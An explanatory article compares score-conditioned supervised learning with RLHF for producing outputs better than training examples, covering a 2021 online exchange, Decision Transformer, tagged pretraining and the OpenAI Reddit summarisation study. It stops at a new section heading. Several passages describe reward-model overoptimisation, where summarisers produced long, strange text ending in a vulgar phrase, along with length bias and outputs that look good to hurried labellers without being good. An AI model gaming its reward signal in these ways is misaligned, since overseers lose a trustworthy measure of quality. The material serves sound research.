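# Can supervised learning on scored examples produce outputs better than any it was shown?

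## The proposal and the dispute that produced it

Supervised learning is the most common way of training a machine-learning model. A developer collects inputs and the answers the model should give, called targets or labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions come close to them. The target may be the name of the animal in a photograph, the next word on a web page, a summary that a person wrote, or the grade someone else gave that summary. A model that learns to write from human examples in this way seems bound to write about as well as the people who supplied them, unless the examples carry grades. With grades, the model could learn what separates the good examples from the bad, and a user could ask it for good ones, or even for something a little better than any example in the training data.

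Charlie Steiner proposed this idea in 2021 in an online discussion with Ajeya Cotra. Steiner works on the conceptual side of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), and Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Cotra argued that a model had improved on people because of a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each side wrote a few paragraphs, and neither offered an experiment comparing the two methods.

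### Imitation, conditioning and reward

Suppose a woman writes a 300-word post on an internet forum. She lent her flatmate 400 dollars for rent, he spent it on concert tickets, and she wants to know whether to bring it up before they renew the lease. Ten people each write a one-sentence summary of the post. One writes "My flatmate owes me money." Another writes "Flatmate spent the rent money I lent him on concert tickets; do I bring it up before we renew the lease?" Readers grade the summaries out of ten. The first gets a 3 and the second gets a 7, the highest grade in the batch. The average is 5. A real dataset would hold many thousands of posts, but suppose the highest grade there is also 7.

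The developer's simplest option is to ignore the grades and train the model to imitate the people's summaries. The model learns p(y | x), the probability that one of these people would write summary *y* after reading post *x*. If the training succeeds completely, the model's summaries will vary just as the people's do, and readers would give them an average grade of about 5.

Alternatively, the developer can place the grade *s* in the input, so that the model learns p(y | x, s). To use this score-conditioned model, somebody enters a new post along with the grade 7. Conditioning means fixing the value of one quantity and asking what the others look like given that value. Bayes' rule, a standard identity of probability, shows what the request amounts to:

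p(y | x, s) ∝ p(y | x) · p(s | x, y)

The right-hand side weights each summary that people would write by the chance that readers would have given it the requested grade. A request for a 7 therefore works like a filter on ordinary human writing. A request for an 8 can't be interpreted this way, because no summary in the data earned an 8. The right-hand side is zero for every summary on record, so the model's output depends on how it extends the pattern it found between grades 3 and 7.

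RLHF uses the readers' judgements differently. Readers typically compare two summaries of the same post and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to assign each summary a score, r(x, y), so that the preferred summary in each pair scores higher. This step is itself supervised learning, with the readers' choices as targets. The summariser then writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the summariser to raise the average r(x, y). Nobody has to have written a good summary first. If the summariser produces a phrasing that none of the ten people used, and the reward model gives it a high score, that phrasing becomes more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from human-written text, because training without one tends to end in repetitive or bizarre output.

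### The exchange under Cotra's post

Cotra's post, from March 2021, argued that researchers should practise alignment on the models they already had. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. Its training data included so much medical text that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue internet text, so when someone asked it about a symptom, it tended to write what such a stranger would. Cotra called such models "narrowly superhuman". Rohin Shah (2021), in *The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3*, explained that a narrowly superhuman model has more knowledge or "latent capability" than its overseers or users. By that definition, GPT-3 was narrowly superhuman at medical advice relative to laypeople, and Shah thought it might be relative to doctors too, because its knowledge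 was so broad.

Cotra had in mind "fuzzy" tasks such as giving advice, summarising and writing stories, where no simple program can compute whether an answer is good. She doubted that human demonstrations alone would be enough for these tasks and guessed that RLHF would probably be necessary. The closest example was a 2020 OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, in which, as Shah noted, the RLHF model outperformed the human-written reference summaries.

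Steiner agreed that such work had value, but his biggest concern was that the practice problems would be too easy. He argued that anyone who wanted expert medical advice from GPT-3 could train it further on a collection of such advice. A slightly more sophisticated method would be to train it to predict advice along with a score for its quality, then condition on a high score. At this stage he was objecting to the choice of problem more than proposing a rival to RLHF. He thought that if ordinary training solved the medical case, researchers would learn little from it about harder cases such as moral advice.

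Cotra replied that supervised learning would not be enough for anyone who kept to her standard of tasks where the model outperforms people. She wrote that RLHF was roughly how the summarisation model had improved on humans instead of simply imitating them. Steiner agreed that these were good points, but he thought supervised learning could "broadly replicate" the summarisation result. He hoped that a model would learn "a dimension of variation" for goodness, and that this dimension would generalise well even when the user asked for a level slightly outside any of the training examples.

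Cotra's argument, as she stated it, has a gap. She compared RLHF with imitation, which discards the grades. Score-conditioned training keeps them, so imitation's failure to beat its examples is only weak evidence against score-conditioned training. But Steiner gave no reason to expect the learned dimension to extend beyond the data. He described this as a hope, and qualified it further with the word "slightly".

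Another participant, Quintin Pope, proposed a closely related idea in the same discussion. He suggested finding passages of training text that do something well and marking them with a plain-language tag, such as "give correct medical advice", for as many goals as possible. A user could later use the tag to get that behaviour. This is also conditioning, but on words instead of a number. The difference matters for Steiner's purposes because numbers are ordered, so a user can ask for an 8 instead of a 7, but there is no obvious tag for something better than "correct".

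### Three levels of claim

Much of the disagreement dissolves once one asks what the model's output is supposed to be better than.

The model's output might be better than the average example. In the flatmate case, the model would reliably write summaries that score 7, where the ten people averaged 5. This claim is modest but useful, since few people write at their best every time. The model only needs to distinguish the kinds of summary that earned a 7 and produce that kind for a new post. Filtering the examples by score would be enough to achieve this.

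The output might be better than the best example. For instance, readers might grade a new summary 8 when nothing in the training data got more than a 7. Such a summary is difficult to produce, but readers can still check that it is better by grading it as they graded the old ones.

The output might also be better than the labellers can judge. Suppose the woman's post mentions in passing that both tenants signed a joint lease. This fact decides what she can safely do, but none of the labellers knows any tenancy law, so they give a 7 both to a summary that includes it and to one that leaves it out. The grades don't reflect the difference, so fitting them perfectly would not teach a model to prefer the better summary. Showing that a model had reached this level would require a judge who knows more than the labellers.

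The two of them discussed the summarisation result as a success at beating the average example. The model's win over the reference summaries shows that it beats what people typically wrote for those posts, but not whether it beats the best summary anyone could have written. Cotra acknowledged in her post that the model's summaries did not really exceed what the human workers could evaluate, except in the sense that the researchers had got better judgements out of those workers through training, quality control and easier questions.

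So Steiner's claim that supervised learning could broadly replicate the result required only outputs better than the average example, which the identity above already makes plausible. His hope for "superhuman domains" required outputs slightly better than the best example. In medicine, he expected a text model only to give the same substantive advice as a human expert, perhaps with a slightly superhuman explanation. He did not expect it to infer conditions or treatments that experts had missed.

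Cotra wanted outputs better than the labellers can judge, and she did not claim that RLHF is enough to produce them. She listed techniques that would probably have to be added: breaking a task into parts, training models to explain their decisions, and ways to amplify human feedback or remove noise from it. She also proposed "sandwiching", in which people who know less than a model try to train it as well as experts could. Score-conditioning has the same limitation as RLHF. When both methods learn about quality from the same people's judgements, a difference those people cannot see affects neither the score nor the reward model.

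### What "superhuman" means without a fixed goal

All three levels depend on "better" having a settled meaning. In a later post, Steiner ranked some tasks by how far that is true. He considered superhuman addition and chess easy to define, painting kinda tricky, and deciding what to do in an ethical dilemma definitely tricky. Chess is clear because it has a fixed goal, which is to win within the rules. A player who wins more is better, and this definition doesn't depend on any limit to human skill. Cotra had earlier used the board game Go in the same way. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that the best human players could not reliably recognise as good, but this doesn't matter for its training because a computer can determine who won.

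Nobody can write down the equivalent of "win the game" for ethical advice. Yet people commonly imagine that a future system could handle moral questions better than they do. Steiner traced this to people's preferences about their own preferences, such as the wish to be more generous or not to want cigarettes. People find that their values fall short of their own standards, and "superhuman ethics" would mean something closer to those standards. The idea makes sense, but it provides no way to score answers, and Steiner remarked that even human experts disagree on moral questions. He also asked what would count as success if the crowd workers labelling the data leaned against abortion and the experts checking the result leaned in favour of it. A model that learned from the workers and satisfied the experts would have departed from its labels, and it is far from obvious that the workers should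 call this an improvement.

Cotra drew the boundary at how hard it is for evaluators to tell what is going on, rather than at morality, because this can be as hard in medicine as in ethics. But evaluators' difficulty in judging and moral disagreement are separate obstacles. Readers who know no tenancy law misjudge the true quality of the flatmate summary, and a lawyer could correct them. When readers disagree about abortion, there may be no mistake that anyone could correct, and the meaning of a higher score depends on whose scores the developer collected.

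Summaries of forum posts are more like chess than abortion in that readers can check them against the post for accuracy, which helps explain why they became the test case. Taste still matters, since one reader wants the concert tickets mentioned and another wants only the question. Calling a model "superhuman" on such a task requires saying whose work it surpasses and who judges that it does. Cotra's definition covers the first point. She asked only that a model be better than some salient large group in a particular context, such as crowd workers or the users of a programming forum.

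### What the hypothesis depends on

For Steiner's proposal to work, the model must first learn how the score relates to the text. If the grades are noisy, or explain little of how the summaries differ, a model can predict human writing almost as well without them, and requesting a different score will have little effect on the output. The model may also learn a stand-in for quality. In the flatmate example, the summary graded 7 is much longer than the one graded 3, so a model that had learned only "longer is better" would fit both grades. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained of a broader version of this problem in Quanta Magazine (2022), comparing models to students who cram and do well on the test without really learning the material.

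Whether the model can go from 7 to 8 depends partly on how much it knows that its usual outputs don't show. Abram Demski, another participant in the 2021 discussion, described two ends of a spectrum. At one end, GPT-3 has an accurate picture of the world but reproduces human errors because its training text contains them. At the other, it knows very little, and its apparent stupidity is real. In the first case, a request for an unusually high score could draw on the hidden knowledge. In the second, the model can only exaggerate whatever distinguished the 7s from the 5s. Demski thought both were broadly possible, and the exchange gave no way to decide between them.

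The last condition concerns the grades, which record what readers liked. John Wentworth objected to Cotra's post because he expected any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to produce outputs that look good to the people judging them without being good. Another commenter replied that for many problems, especially in mathematics and physics, checking a solution is far easier than finding one, so solutions that look good tend to be good. A summary of a 300-word post about a flatmate is probably easy to check. But readers in a hurry may grade it without going back to the post, and if they tend to favour summaries that sound confident, the model will learn that a confident tone is part of what earns a 7. A request for an 8 would then produce a more confident summary, whether or not it was more accurate.

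## Training on scored examples and asking for a high score

Steiner's proposal needed a training method, and by 2021 researchers who worked on game-playing agents had already built one. It has four steps. The developer collects outputs, which may be summaries by people, moves by a game-playing program or pages from the web. A reader or a reward model gives each output a score. The developer then trains a model on prompts, scores and outputs together, adjusting it to make the average of

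−log p(y | x, s)

as small as possible. This quantity is small when the model gives a high probability to the output *y* that really did earn score *s* on prompt *x*. Finally, a user enters a new prompt along with a high score.

In the flatmate example, the model learns to predict the summary about the concert tickets when given the post with a 7, and "My flatmate owes me money" when given the post with a 3. Training doesn't favour the better summary, since it penalises errors on the 3s as much as errors on the 7s. The model favours better summaries only when the user types a 7. Poor examples can therefore stay in the data, where they still teach the model about language and about what separates a 3 from a 7.

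### Rewards as inputs

The game-playing agents in this research take a series of actions, and the rewards they collect add up to a return. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning often predicts the return each action will bring and favours the actions with high predictions. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed instead making the desired return an input, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", and the action the output.

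The training examples are the agent's past games, each labeled afterward with the score it earned. Even a badly played game that earns 12 points is a correct example of how to earn 12 points, so every past game is a correct response to some command. Schmidhuber also described a "more than" command, which the agent learns from all the past games that scored above the stated amount.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) put the idea into practice in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their program stored the best games so far and trained a network on them. It then set target returns between the average of the top games and one standard deviation above that average, and added the resulting games to the store. It was competitive with standard algorithms on three of four simulated tasks. The program routinely set targets somewhat higher than its good games had earned,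 as Steiner would later suggest for text. But it then played the game and recorded the actual return, a correction that isn't available with a fixed collection of graded summaries.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) dropped the loop and trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, on a fixed set of recorded games. They fed it sequences of three repeating items: the return still to come, the current situation and the action taken. To use the model, they entered a target return, carried out the action it produced, reduced the target by the reward earned, and repeated.

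The table shows when the method works, using their results averaged over three simulated walking and running tasks. A score of 100 matches an expert policy.

| Source of the data | Imitating everything | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One partly trained policy | 61 | 61 |
| All the practice of an agent on its way to that level | 23 | 62 |
| Half partly trained policy, half expert | 59 | 101 |

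Asking for a high return brought no improvement on average when all the data came from a single policy of middling skill, but it helped a great deal when the data mixed good and bad play. On the mixed expert data, the model played about as well as the expert that supplied half of it, and therefore much better than the average example.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the Decision Transformer did more than imitate the best part of its data. They trained other models to imitate only the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the recorded play, ranked by return. On most tasks, the Decision Transformer was roughly level with the best of these imitators. Its advantage was convenience, since the only way to find the right percentage was to try each imitator in the environment.

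### Good and bad tags on text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The researchers wanted models that avoid offensive text, models that don't reveal personal information, and models that write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. For each aim, an automatic scorer graded every sentence or line of the training data. The researchers put a "good" tag before each segment that reached a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. To generate text, they started the model off with the "good" tag.

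Their models were small even for the time, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. The researchers compared the tags with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering discards low-scoring documents, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of low-scoring segments, and the other two methods give high-scoring text more weight in training.

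On offensiveness, the scorer gave the ordinary model's output an average toxicity of 0.0141 and the tagged model's output 0.0011. Filtering came close to tagging and beat it on code style, but on two of the three tasks it did the most damage to the model's general ability, which the researchers measured by how far its predictions strayed from those of a much larger model. The tagged models kept most of their ability. They were slightly better than ordinary models at predicting the last word of a passage but worse than filtered models at programming problems. This fits the reasoning behind the recipe, which is that tagging lets a model learn from the bad documents that filtering discards.

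Early feedback also worked better than late feedback. On personal information, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. Models trained with tags only in the last half of training scored 0.0018, and those with tags only in the last tenth scored 0.0023. The tagged models also held up better when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output over ten rounds. Even so, their scores got worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

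Korbak and colleagues evaluated the models with the same scorers that had produced the tags, so the results show only that the models learned what the scorers measure. They also tried RLHF-style training with a penalty for drifting from the original model, but left it out because it did not match supervised fine-tuning. They gave no figures for that comparison, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

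The results also don't test Steiner's larger hope, because with only two tags a user cannot ask for anything better than "good". The tagged model may not even have matched the "good" sentences it learned from. The cut-off for a "good" sentence was a toxicity of 0.00056, and the model's average output scored about twice that. The comparison is rough, because toxicity was measured on single sentences in the training data and on longer samples in the evaluation.

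### How conditioning reweights the source policy

The earlier form of Bayes' rule, in which a request for a 7 filters ordinary human writing, left out a constant. Let π₀(y | x) be the source policy, meaning the probability that the people or model behind the data would produce output *y* for prompt *x*. Dividing by p(s | x), the overall chance of score *s* on this prompt, makes the probabilities add up to 1 and gives the distribution that a perfectly trained score-conditioned model would follow:

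p(y | x, s) = π₀(y | x) · p(s | x, y) / p(s | x)

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for actions and returns. The fraction multiplies each output's probability. It is above 1 for outputs that earn the score more often than average and below 1 for the others. Since p(s | x, y) cannot exceed 1, the fraction cannot exceed 1/p(s | x). If a tenth of all summaries of a post earn a 7, asking for a 7 makes no summary more than ten times as likely as before.

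RLHF reweights the source policy too, in its usual form. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *r* is the reward model's score. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the outputs of π, and it measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The number β sets the price of moving. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

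where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

Suppose people write only three kinds of summary of the flatmate post: vague, adequate and sharp. The table gives the share of each kind and its chance of getting a 7. For RLHF, let the reward be that chance.

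| Summary | Source policy | Chance of a 7 | Conditioned on a 7 | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Adequate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Sharp | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Overall chance of a 7 | 0.26 | | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

Conditioning raises the overall chance of a 7 from 0.26 to 0.45, but the adequate summary is still more common than the sharp one because people write it three times as often. RLHF can shift the probabilities less than this or much more, depending on β. As β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the sharp summary. Conditioning is the special case of the RLHF formula in which β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the chance of earning the score.

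If there were a fourth summary that would certainly get a 7 but that nobody ever writes, its share under the source policy would be zero. Both formulas multiply that share by a finite number, so neither method would ever produce the summary.

In practice, a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, which RLHF can raise much more than conditioning can. If the fourth summary has a probability of one in a million, conditioning can multiply that probability by at most 1/0.26, or about 4. RLHF with β at 0.1 multiplies it by about 70, and a smaller β multiplies it by more. This makes RLHF more likely to produce something that no one in the data wrote, but also more likely to produce a strange output that the reward model has scored too high.

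### Why a perfect conditional model may barely improve

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculated how much conditioning can improve results. He assumed that each outcome is either a success or a failure, such as a summary that gets a 7 or doesn't, and that the model has learned the conditional distribution exactly.

His simplest example has two slot-machine arms. One pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. The source policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds half the time. Among its successes, 49.5 per cent came from the worse arm and 50.5 per cent from the better one, and the conditioned policy pulls the arms in exactly those proportions. Its success rate is

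0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

Always pulling the better arm would give a success rate of 0.505, so conditioning has achieved one per cent of the possible improvement. More data would not help, because the model has already learned exactly what this method trains it to do. The RLHF formula could put 99 per cent of the pulls on the better arm, but only with β at about 0.002, and only if the reward model could reliably detect a difference of one percentage point between the arms.

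Russo proved that exact conditioning solves an optimisation problem of a familiar type. In a trust-region problem, one looks for the largest improvement available without moving the policy beyond a set distance, because estimates based on the old policy's behaviour become unreliable further away. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, approximates a trust-region method that measures distance by a form of KL divergence. Conditioning implicitly uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

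χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

Dividing by π₀(y) makes the χ² divergence rise sharply when a new policy adds probability to an output that the source policy rarely produced, while dropping a common output raises it little. Suppose the source policy takes an action with a small probability δ. Under a fixed limit on the χ² divergence, the most probability a new policy can give that action shrinks in proportion to √δ. Under a fixed limit on the KL divergence used in RLHF, it shrinks in proportion to 1/log(1/δ), which is far slower. For an action with a probability of one in a million, √δ is 0.001 and 1/log(1/δ) is about 0.07.

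The data, rather than the developer, determine the size of the trust region through a quantity Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance of the success rate across the source policy's choices, divided by the square of the average success rate. At every state (every point where the policy must choose), action-influence equals both the relative improvement from conditioning and the χ² distance that the policy moves.

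The three-summary example confirms this. The success rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 have an average of 0.26 and a variance of 0.0504, and 0.0504/0.26² is 0.75. The success rate rises from 0.26 to 0.45, a relative gain of 75 per cent, and the χ² distance between the two columns of probabilities is also 0.75. For the slot machine, all three quantities are 0.0001.

When a language model writes a summary, each token is a separate choice, and the state is the text so far. The improvement in Russo's identity is then the gain from changing the choice at one point and following the source policy afterwards. Changing every choice gains at least as much, so exact conditioning never makes a policy worse. A developer can also predict the size of the gain, without generating or grading new summaries, by measuring how far the conditioned model's token probabilities differ from the source model's.

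This theorem helps explain the Decision Transformer results. In data from one partly trained policy, the policy's choices presumably caused little variation in success, so conditioning had little to amplify. Likewise, if ten competent people write nearly equivalent summaries, training on the graded summaries and asking for a high score would yield almost no improvement, however accurate the grades are.

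### When a high score is a lucky one

Russo's theorem requires each output to be labelled a success or a failure, but real scores usually run along a scale. He gave a way to convert scores into labels that preserves the guarantee. He rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then labels each output a success with probability equal to its score, so an output that scored 0.7 has a 70% chance of being labelled a success. Raising the success rate then raises the average score. But developers more often choose a cut-off and count every output above it as a success.

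A cut-off can help. Russo compared the improvement it brings, at a given state, with the improvement from the faithful conversion:

improvement with cut-off / improvement without = √(action-influence with cut-off / action-influence without) × correlation

The correlation measures whether the choices that tend to clear the cut-off are also the choices with high average scores. A high cut-off often separates the choices more sharply, which raises the first factor. If the cut-off is too high, clearing it depends more on luck, and the correlation falls and can turn negative.

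He illustrated this with a slot machine of 100 arms. One arm reliably pays about 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts cluster near 0 and near 1. With a moderately high cut-off, the reliable arm nearly always counts as a success and the others mostly don't, so conditioning does much better than it would with the faithful conversion. With a cut-off close to 1, the reliable arm rarely counts as a success and the others often do, so the conditioned policy does worse than pulling arms at random.

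Asking for one exact score carries the same risk. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always scores slightly less than 1, say 0.9, and the other scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Only the second action ever scores 1, so a model asked for 1 will always choose it and will score 0.1 on average.

How far this applies to text depends on who does the scoring. A reward model normally gives the same summary the same score every time, so luck plays no part, although the score may still be wrong. With individual readers, the score depends partly on who happens to read the summary. If a summary full of jokes gets a 10 from half of its readers and a 2 from the rest, and a plain one gets an 8 from everybody, asking for a 10 will favour the one with jokes, even though its average score is lower.

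### What a trained network adds

The discussion so far assumes a perfect model, but Russo also bounded the effect of an imperfect fit. For text, if the network's average prediction loss per whole output, measured on successful outputs, exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most √(Δ/2). An excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows a difference of up to 0.1 in either direction. This worst case is 2,000 times the gain in the two-armed example, so a real network can reduce the success rate where exact conditioning could not.

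A network can also choose an action when asked for a return missing from its data, which exact conditioning can't do. Srivastava and colleagues explained the difference with a toy world of four states that allows only three different games. For each situation and desired return, one can tabulate how often each action led to that return, as a proportion. The complete table has four rows. From the starting state, it gives one action for earning 2 points in a single step and another for earning 1. It has no row for 3 points, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

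A network trained on the same games will produce some action for a request of 3, because it computes a smooth function of the number it receives. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and watched how fast it flew should be able to work out that making it fly faster takes more force. Brandfonbrener and colleagues wrote, more formally, that low-return examples can inform the network's behaviour at high returns if the set of functions it can represent is small and suitably structured. Steiner's phrase "dimension of variation" expresses a hope that goodness in text has this structure.

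A network's output doesn't automatically depend on the requested score. Srivastava and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train plain networks that received the command as just another input. They had more success with designs in which the command multiplies the network's internal signals, which makes the output more likely to depend on it. For one agent with such a design, trained to land a simulated spacecraft, the correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98. Some other agents didn't produce very low returns on request, perhaps because the later stages of training had used mostly high-scoring games.

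Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found looser control in a version of the Decision Transformer that takes a target for safety costs as well as one for reward. Depending on the task, the model incurred a higher safety cost than requested, stayed needlessly far below the target, or did both at different settings. The targets therefore needed calibration, and their method tunes them by trying them out cautiously in the real environment.

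A network might also exceed its examples by recombining them. If one writer's summary opens well and another's ends well, a summary that joins the two could be better than either. Chen and colleagues reported a small success of this kind when they trained a model on random walks through a graph, then requested the highest plausible return at each step, and the model produced shortest paths. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues argued, from theory and experiments, that return-conditioned training cannot in general join good parts of different games, even with unlimited data. Each game has only one score, so a good opening followed by a bad ending gets a low score. Methods that estimate the value of each intermediate position don't have this problem.

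The existing guarantees cover only returns that appear in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that conditioning recovers the best policy when outcomes are predictable and the data contain the return that policy would earn. Wachi and colleagues showed that the gap between requested and actual returns becomes small as the data grow, under several technical assumptions, including that the requested return has a positive density in the data. Schmidhuber suggested that an agent could request twice the highest return it had ever achieved, which neither guarantee covers.

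## Evidence from summarisation and similar tasks

The OpenAI experiment that Cotra and Steiner argued about compared RLHF with imitation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to judge the results. None of their models took a score as input, so the experiment doesn't test Steiner's method, but it sets the standard his method would have to match. Later studies used supervised training on the same posts or on similar tasks, and one of them compared a score-conditioned model and an RLHF model against the same baseline.

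### How the summarisation experiment worked

The posts came from TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read"), a dataset of about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships. The posters' own summaries became the reference summaries, so ordinary forum users wrote the human baseline.

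The researchers trained language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to imitate the reference summaries. They also hired contractors to compare pairs of summaries. Before reading the post, a contractor wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The contractor then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how clearly. This produced 64,832 comparisons.

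To build the reward model, the researchers gave a copy of the supervised model a new output, a single number r(x, y), and trained it to make the average of

log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

as large as possible, where *y₁* is the summary the labeller preferred and *y₂* is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in reward into a probability. If the sharp summary of the flatmate post gets a reward one point higher than the vague one, the model is predicting that a reader will choose it 73 per cent of the time. A two-point difference means 88 per cent. PPO then adjusted the summariser to raise the reward, with the KL penalty described earlier and β set to 0.05.

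The labellers compared human summaries, imitations of them, and summaries from newer models, which the researchers kept adding. In more than 8,000 of the comparisons, both summaries came from an earlier RLHF model. A supervised model later trained on this dataset therefore learns partly from RLHF's output.

### Results on Reddit posts

In the main test, labellers compared a model's summary with the reference summary and chose the better one, so a model that matched the references would win half the time. The figures for the larger RLHF model come from OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post about the same work.

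| Model | Preferred to the reference summary |
|---|---|
| Imitation, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| RLHF, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion parameters | 70% |
| The same, corrected for length | 65% |

The imitating model lost slightly more often than it won, even though it was ten times the size of the smaller RLHF model. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave an overall score of 7 to 45 per cent of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 23 per cent of the reference summaries and 20 per cent of the summaries from an imitating model of the same size.

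One published example shows the kind of mistake that separates these models. A woman with two jobs had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so the boss had left her off the rota for the week. The imitating model wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week, which is not in the post, and scored 3. The larger RLHF model got the facts right and scored 5, while the woman's own summary scored 6.

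Length accounts for some of RLHF's advantage, because the labellers tended to like longer summaries and the RLHF models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each preference from the models that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero, as if the summaries were equally long. The larger RLHF model still won 65 per cent of the time, but length explained about a third of the gap between it and the imitating model of the same size.

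The reward model gave more weight to length than the labellers did. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. This is a mild case of the "longer is better" stand-in from the flatmate example, and a supervised model trained on the same reward model's scores would learn the same bias.

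The comparison was also uneven, because the imitating models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while RLHF used thousands of hours of careful labelling. A fairer test would have been to pay people to write excellent summaries for the same number of hours, then train a model to imitate those, but the researchers said that they could not afford it. They also didn't train a supervised model on the comparisons or the reward model's scores. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF with quality labels beats imitation learning that doesn't use such labels.

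### Better than the average summary, but probably not the best

A preference rate of 70 per cent against reference summaries suggests that the model's summaries are better than the typical reference. The rating scale can't show that they are better than the best references, because nearly a quarter of the reference summaries scored 7, the maximum.

The reward model has no such ceiling. OpenAI reported that the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. If 1% of the reference summaries scored higher, that would be more than a thousand across the dataset. The comparison is rough, since some posts are easier to summarise than others and the reward model makes mistakes. Still, it suggests that RLHF's success on this task didn't require outputs beyond the training range. OpenAI also wrote that its models had likely not reached human-level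 performance, because the reference summaries were not of the highest possible quality.

This supports Steiner's claim that supervised learning could broadly replicate the result, since a score-conditioned model would only need to reliably write outputs that score 7, not 8.

The experiment includes a second piece of evidence in his favour. Besides PPO, Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-N, in which the supervised model writes N summaries of a post and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-N involves no reinforcement learning and only filters the supervised model's output, much as conditioning on a high score does. At a given average reward, labellers judged the summaries from best-of-N and PPO to be of similar quality. So on this task much of the improvement seems to have come from the reward model, and PPO was one of several ways to use it.

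PPO moved the model much further from its starting point. The researchers calculated the KL divergence of best-of-N from the supervised model with the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 1.2 for the best of 8 and 5.2 for the best of 512. Conditioning covers similar distances. When every summary has a fixed score, asking for the top hundredth of a model's summaries produces a divergence of log 100, or 4.6. The final 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model had a divergence of 14, and best-of-N would need more than three million candidates per post to reach that. Much of this distance may have been wasted, given that PPO had the larger divergence even when the two methods earned the same reward.

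The practical drawback of best-of-N is that the model must write and score N summaries for every request. RLHF does most of its computation in advance, which took about 320 GPU-days for the larger model (equivalent to one GPU, the type of processor used for this work, running for 320 days). A score-conditioned model might avoid both the repeated sampling and the RLHF training, if it can learn the filter well enough.

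### What happened when optimisation went too far

The reward model only approximated the labellers' preferences, so the researchers tested how far they could optimise a summariser against it. They trained several summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the summaries with the references.

A strong penalty kept the summariser close to the supervised model, and loosening it a little improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, labellers liked the summaries less, even though the predicted reward kept rising.

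OpenAI published an example from this far end of the curve, a summary of a post by a 28-year-old man asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with an unrelated, vulgar demand for a change of "policy". Other summaries from the same model ended with nearly the same phrase. The summaries were long and strange but still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

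The summariser that produced these examples had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final RLHF models. Exact conditioning on a score that occurs in the data can't cause a divergence that large, but this limit does not apply when the requested score is outside the training range.

Overoptimisation also occurs with best-of-N. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models.

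### News articles and the quality of the human baseline

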